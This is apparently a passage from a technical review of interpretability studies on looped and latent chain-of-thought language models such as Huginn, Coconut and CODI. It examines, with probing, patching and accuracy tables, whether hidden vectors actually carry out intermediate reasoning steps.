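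The linear maps behind the Jacobian lens also suggest that Huginn repeats its work. The map leading to the end of pass 8 was almost identical to the corresponding map for pass 12, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991, where 1 means the same direction. Shifting one map by a pass lowered the similarity to 0.43. So on average, the block has the same effect in both places. Some of the similarity follows from settling, since the same layers acting on nearly the same vectors must respond to small changes in nearly the same way.

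#### Do harder problems need more passes?

If each pass through the loop handled one reasoning step, longer problems should take more passes. Olszowiec and colleagues found almost no sign of this in competition math. The number of times the most likely token changed during the loop differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest levels. In simple arithmetic, however, Huginn changed its predictions more often with three-digit numbers (1.7 times per token) than with one-digit numbers (1.3 times).

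The harder problems may only have needed longer solutions, as in earlier tests of depth in ordinary models. Wang and Reid avoid this by asking for a single word or number, and their harder questions still took more passes. A larger test could use chains of two, three and four facts with one-word answers, and replace each linking fact at each pass in turn. If the loop works in steps, replacing a fact further along the chain should have its greatest effect at a later pass.

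More passes can help when a model has to get a whole sequence right. Popescu and colleagues trained looped and ordinary versions of Llama 3.2 1B on the same examples of calling software tools. On requests that need several calls to one tool, the looped version scored 31.0% with eight passes, and the ordinary version scored 14.0%. On requests that need calls to several different tools, they scored 6.0% and 5.0%, respectively. Accuracy on tasks with several calls generally rose with the number of passes.

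This is compatible with most tokens being fixed early. If each token independently had an 85% chance of being fixed at the first pass, a 30-token call would have less than a 1% chance of being fully fixed by then. Later passes could improve the result by correcting a few tokens, whether or not each pass takes a new reasoning step.

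## Do models that reason in hidden vectors carry out every step?

Small models that reason in hidden vectors can form every intermediate value when a problem takes two or three steps. In longer problems, researchers can usually find only the last one or two values. Studies of larger models, with up to 14 billion parameters, disagree about how much, if anything, the hidden vectors contribute.

### How a hidden vector replaces a written step

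When a model writes out its reasoning, it reduces each final vector to a single token. According to *The Weight of Silence* (2026), this discards whatever else the vector held, such as a second plausible next step. A model with a latent chain of thought takes the vector itself as its next input. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes the main versions with one formula,

$$e_{k+1} = g(h_k),$$

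where $h_k$ is the final-layer vector at hidden position $k$ and $e_{k+1}$ is the next input. Each hidden vector takes a full forward pass, so a result from a late layer can get back to the early layers without becoming text. A looped model also reuses its layers, but it reprocesses the same position, whereas each pass here adds a new position that later ones can attend to.

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced an early version called Coconut, in which $g$ leaves the vector unchanged. They trained a model on written solutions, then replaced the first written step with hidden vectors, then the first two, and so on until no written steps remained. They scored the model only on the remaining text, so a hidden vector doesn't have to copy the step it replaces, as long as it helps the model predict what comes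 next.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaced these stages with a single one in which the same model plays two roles. As the teacher, it learns to write out the steps and the answer. As the student, it produces six hidden vectors and then the answer. A third part of the training pulls the student's internal vectors towards the teacher's at one token, the colon in "The answer is:". With $M$ layers, this part is

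$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac1M\sum_{l=1}^{M}\big|h^{(l)}_{\text{teacher}} - h^{(l)}_{\text{student}}\big|,$$

and it adjusts only the student's side.

The teacher's solutions leave out the last written step, because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it. On school math problems, GPT-2 trained this way scored 43.7%, compared with 44.1% for written steps and 34.1% for Coconut. Keeping the last step lowered CODI's score to 31.7%. Neither method specifies which value belongs in which vector, so researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether the vectors correspond to steps.

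### A two-step problem

Liang and Pan trained CODI models on the multiply-and-add task from the iteration-head study, but with remainders after division by 50:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1 \pmod{50}.$$

Their standard model had three layers with two heads each. It produced six hidden vectors between a start marker and an end marker, and then gave the answer.

For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the first state is 6. The second is 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5, and the answer is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. In problems like this, the logit lens gave the second state (here 5) an average probability between 0.359 and 0.709 in the six hidden vectors, and probes could also read it there. Several heads attend directly to the last input (here 4) from the position that predicts the answer. The model combines the last input with the second state at that position, so the hidden vectors need to hold only the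 5.

Patching supports this account. When the researchers changed the second input, restoring the original activation at the start marker after layer 2 recovered every answer. Restoring it at the first hidden vector recovered about 80% of answers, at the second about 70%, and at later ones none. When they changed the last input instead, restoring the answer position after layer 2 recovered every answer, while restoring the hidden vectors recovered none.

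The 5 already seems to be present at the start marker, which the model processes before it has fed back any hidden vector, so the hidden vectors mostly carry a finished value forward. The model makes one update at the start marker and the other at the answer, and the six vectors between them don't carry out six steps.

Liang and Pan also blocked attention from the answer position to both markers and all six vectors. Accuracy on problems the model had solved fell from 100% to 3.8%. They then reopened one source at a time:

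| Only source left open | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Start marker | 4.9% |
| Vector 1 | 87% |
| Vector 2 | 97% |
| Vector 3 | 94% |
| Vector 4 | 80% |
| Vector 5 | 47% |
| Vector 6 | 28% |
| End marker | 4% |

Vector 4 alone is enough for most answers, even though patching the later vectors had no effect. This is probably because several vectors hold copies of the same value. The model computes later vectors from earlier ones, so changing an early vector also changes those after it. After a change to a late vector, the answer position can still read the earlier copies.

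### Three steps and more

With three steps, the second state could be read early in the hidden vectors and the third near the end marker. Patching gave the same order. Patching the early vectors could repair errors in the first two inputs, and patching the end marker could repair an error in the third. An error in the last input could be repaired only at the answer position. This is the closest the models came to working through a problem step by step in hidden vectors. Most training runs showed this pattern, but in some only the third state appeared. Liang and Pan patched whole residual vectors, so it is unknown whether the same heads and MLPs made both updates.

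From four steps on, most of the states disappear:

| Steps | States readable in the hidden vectors | Intermediate states not found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $s_2$ | None |
| 3 | $s_2$ early, $s_3$ near the end marker | None, in most runs |
| 5 | $s_5$, sometimes with $s_4$ before it | $s_2$, $s_3$, often $s_4$ |
| 7 | $s_7$, sometimes with $s_6$ before it | $s_2$ to $s_5$, often $s_6$ |
| 31 | $s_{31}$, sometimes also $s_{30}$ | All earlier ones |

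The last input still went directly to the answer position. For 31-step problems, the researchers tried 1 to 20 hidden vectors, 2 to 7 layers, and up to 8 heads per layer. None of these changes reliably brought back the earlier states.

### Why the early states can disappear

The arithmetic explains part of this. Multiplying by 25 and adding 1 gives either 1 or 26, whatever the previous state was. If the next input is 2, both lead to 3, so nothing before those two inputs affects the answer. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and erase some information. A model can therefore often work out the answer from the last few inputs and a rough summary of the rest.

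Dividing by a prime number removes this opportunity, because every multiplication can then be undone. The table shows accuracy for models trained on sequences of up to 32 inputs.

| Divide by | Written steps | CODI | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100% | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 43 (prime) | 28.7% | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| 46 | 93.6% | 16.7% | 5.9% |
| 48 | 100% | 91.1% | 45.6% |
| 50 | 100% | 44.0% | 25.8% |

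With 41, even the last intermediate state was no longer readable, and CODI did little better than answering directly. The low score for 46 probably has the same cause. Since 46 is 2 × 23, almost every input preserves the remainder after division by 23, and the model has to track that remainder through the whole problem.

CODI got 44% of problems right for 50, and Liang and Pan trained their probes only on problems it got right. Those may be the problems whose late inputs erased the most, which would make early states look less necessary than they are. The logit lens results cover all the test problems, so they don't have this bias.

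In a second task, each step applies one of eight fixed lookup tables to one of 50 states. The researchers varied how many of the tables were reversible. In five-step problems, the model still formed the full chain of states when no tables were reversible. It tended to keep only late states when some were reversible, and the chain collapsed when all eight were. So the number of steps at which states disappear depends on the task, and four is not a general limit.

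The late states seem to come from the teacher's written solutions. They remained when Liang and Pan removed the alignment between teacher and student, but were no longer reliably present when they also stopped training the teacher. Alignment still matters for accuracy on other tasks. When Shen and colleagues removed it, GPT-2's score on school math fell from 43.7% to 24.5%.

### What other decoding studies found

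Shen and colleagues decoded the hidden vectors of their own model on school math problems it had answered correctly. They counted an intermediate result as found if it was among a vector's five most likely tokens. The decoded results matched the reference solution in 97.1% of cases for one step, 83.9% for two and 75.0% for three. This decline is much gentler than the one Liang and Pan found.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, looked for complete reference solutions in Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Depending on the model, they found one for 65–93% of correct answers and 24–36% of wrong ones. When they looked instead for five solutions taken at random from other problems, they found at least one only 2–8% of the time.

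For these figures, the numbers in a calculation could come from the question. When the hidden vectors had to supply those numbers too, the figures for three of the four models dropped to 8–17%. This fits the direct route in Liang and Pan's small models, where the vectors hold results and the model reads at least the last input from the question.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also changed numbers in the question and checked whether the decoded results changed to match. For Coconut on GPT-2, they could confirm a full solution for 67% of correct answers, even when every step had to pass three such checks. For Coconut on the larger Llama model, the share of confirmed solutions was up to 49 percentage points lower. For CODI, the share differed between model sizes by at most 8 points.

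### Does the model need its hidden vectors?

On two sets of logic problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the models almost always gave the same answer without hidden vectors as with them. Hao and colleagues had argued that Coconut uses its vectors on such problems to explore several branches at once. Coconut might still search while reading the question, but it can do well without the vectors.

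Coconut's training includes written solutions, which may account for part of its reported advantage over models trained only on answers. To separate the effect of this training from that of the hidden vectors, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer directly, after written reasoning, or after reasoning in hidden vectors. On the logic problems, hidden vectors beat direct answers by at most 0.3 percentage points. On school math, the largest gain was 5.9 points, and in two of the four models direct answers did slightly better.

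Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set the six vectors to zero, one at a time, in models with up to 4 billion parameters. On school math, this changed 10–20% of answers or more in several models. On common-sense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. Some vectors, often those in the middle, mattered much more than others. Larger models were less sensitive. Changing an early vector often affected the last vector more than the next one, whereas in written reasoning, changing a step mainly affected the step after it.

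Removing a vector can still give the wrong impression of what it contains. *CALR* (2026) reports that, in another kind of latent model, removing or randomising the vectors cut accuracy from 0.43 to 0.01, but replacing them with vectors from a different problem only lowered it to 0.42. The model needed something in those positions, but its content didn't have to match the problem being solved. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) similarly found that targeted changes to Coconut's vectors had little effect.

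Results from the largest models tested suggest the opposite. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) studied models with 8 and 14 billion parameters that combine written reasoning with hidden vectors. Shuffling the vectors within a block lowered accuracy on competition math, so their order seems to matter. However, accuracy could also have dropped simply because the shuffled order was unnatural.

### What a missing signal can mean

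The model may have carried out every step of the problem 6, 9, 4 even if a probe can't find the intermediate value 5. It could have stored the 5 in a form that a linear probe can't read, or at a position nobody probed. One of Liang and Pan's models, trained to answer directly, stored each state at the position of the next input.

The model could also have grouped the calculation differently. The two updates combine into

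$$s_3 = x_1(x_2x_3) + (x_3 + 1) \pmod{50},$$

which here gives 6 × 36 + 5 = 221, and so 21. This uses every input and never produces a 5.

Two ways of reading the same vectors can also give different results. Li and colleagues measured how strongly each hidden vector favoured "yes" or "no" on questions where the model's answer varied between runs. The model seemed to settle on one answer early when they scored the two answers in a fixed template, but when they decoded the vectors in a separate prompt, both answers still had support until the last vector.

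Patching gives some evidence that the model did not ignore the early steps in Liang and Pan's longer problems. After a change to an early input, restoring certain hidden vectors recovered some of the answers, although the early states were not readable. The effect was generally stronger for later inputs.

An intervention can test for a particular state. *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (2026) argues for changing what the vectors contain while keeping the question fixed, because this tests more than whether the model needs vectors at all. Suppose the question is 6, 9, 4, 3, with states 6, 5 and 21 and the answer 14. A second problem, 2, 6, 5, 3, has states 2, 13 and 16. A researcher could copy activations from the second problem into the first and let the model continue:

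| What the copied activations supply | Resulting answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing the model uses | 14 |
| The second state, 13 | 13 × 4 + 1 → 3, then 3 × 3 + 1 = 10 |
| The third state, 16 | 16 × 3 + 1 = 49 |

If the answer regularly changes to what the second state predicts across many such pairs, the model is using that state. The researcher would have to test groups of positions as well as single ones, since an unchanged copy elsewhere could restore the original answer. If no group has this effect, the model probably doesn't use the second state as a separate value, though it may have combined two updates into one. To show that the model skipped the step, the researcher would have to change the second input in ways that must change the correct answer and find that the model's answer stays the same.
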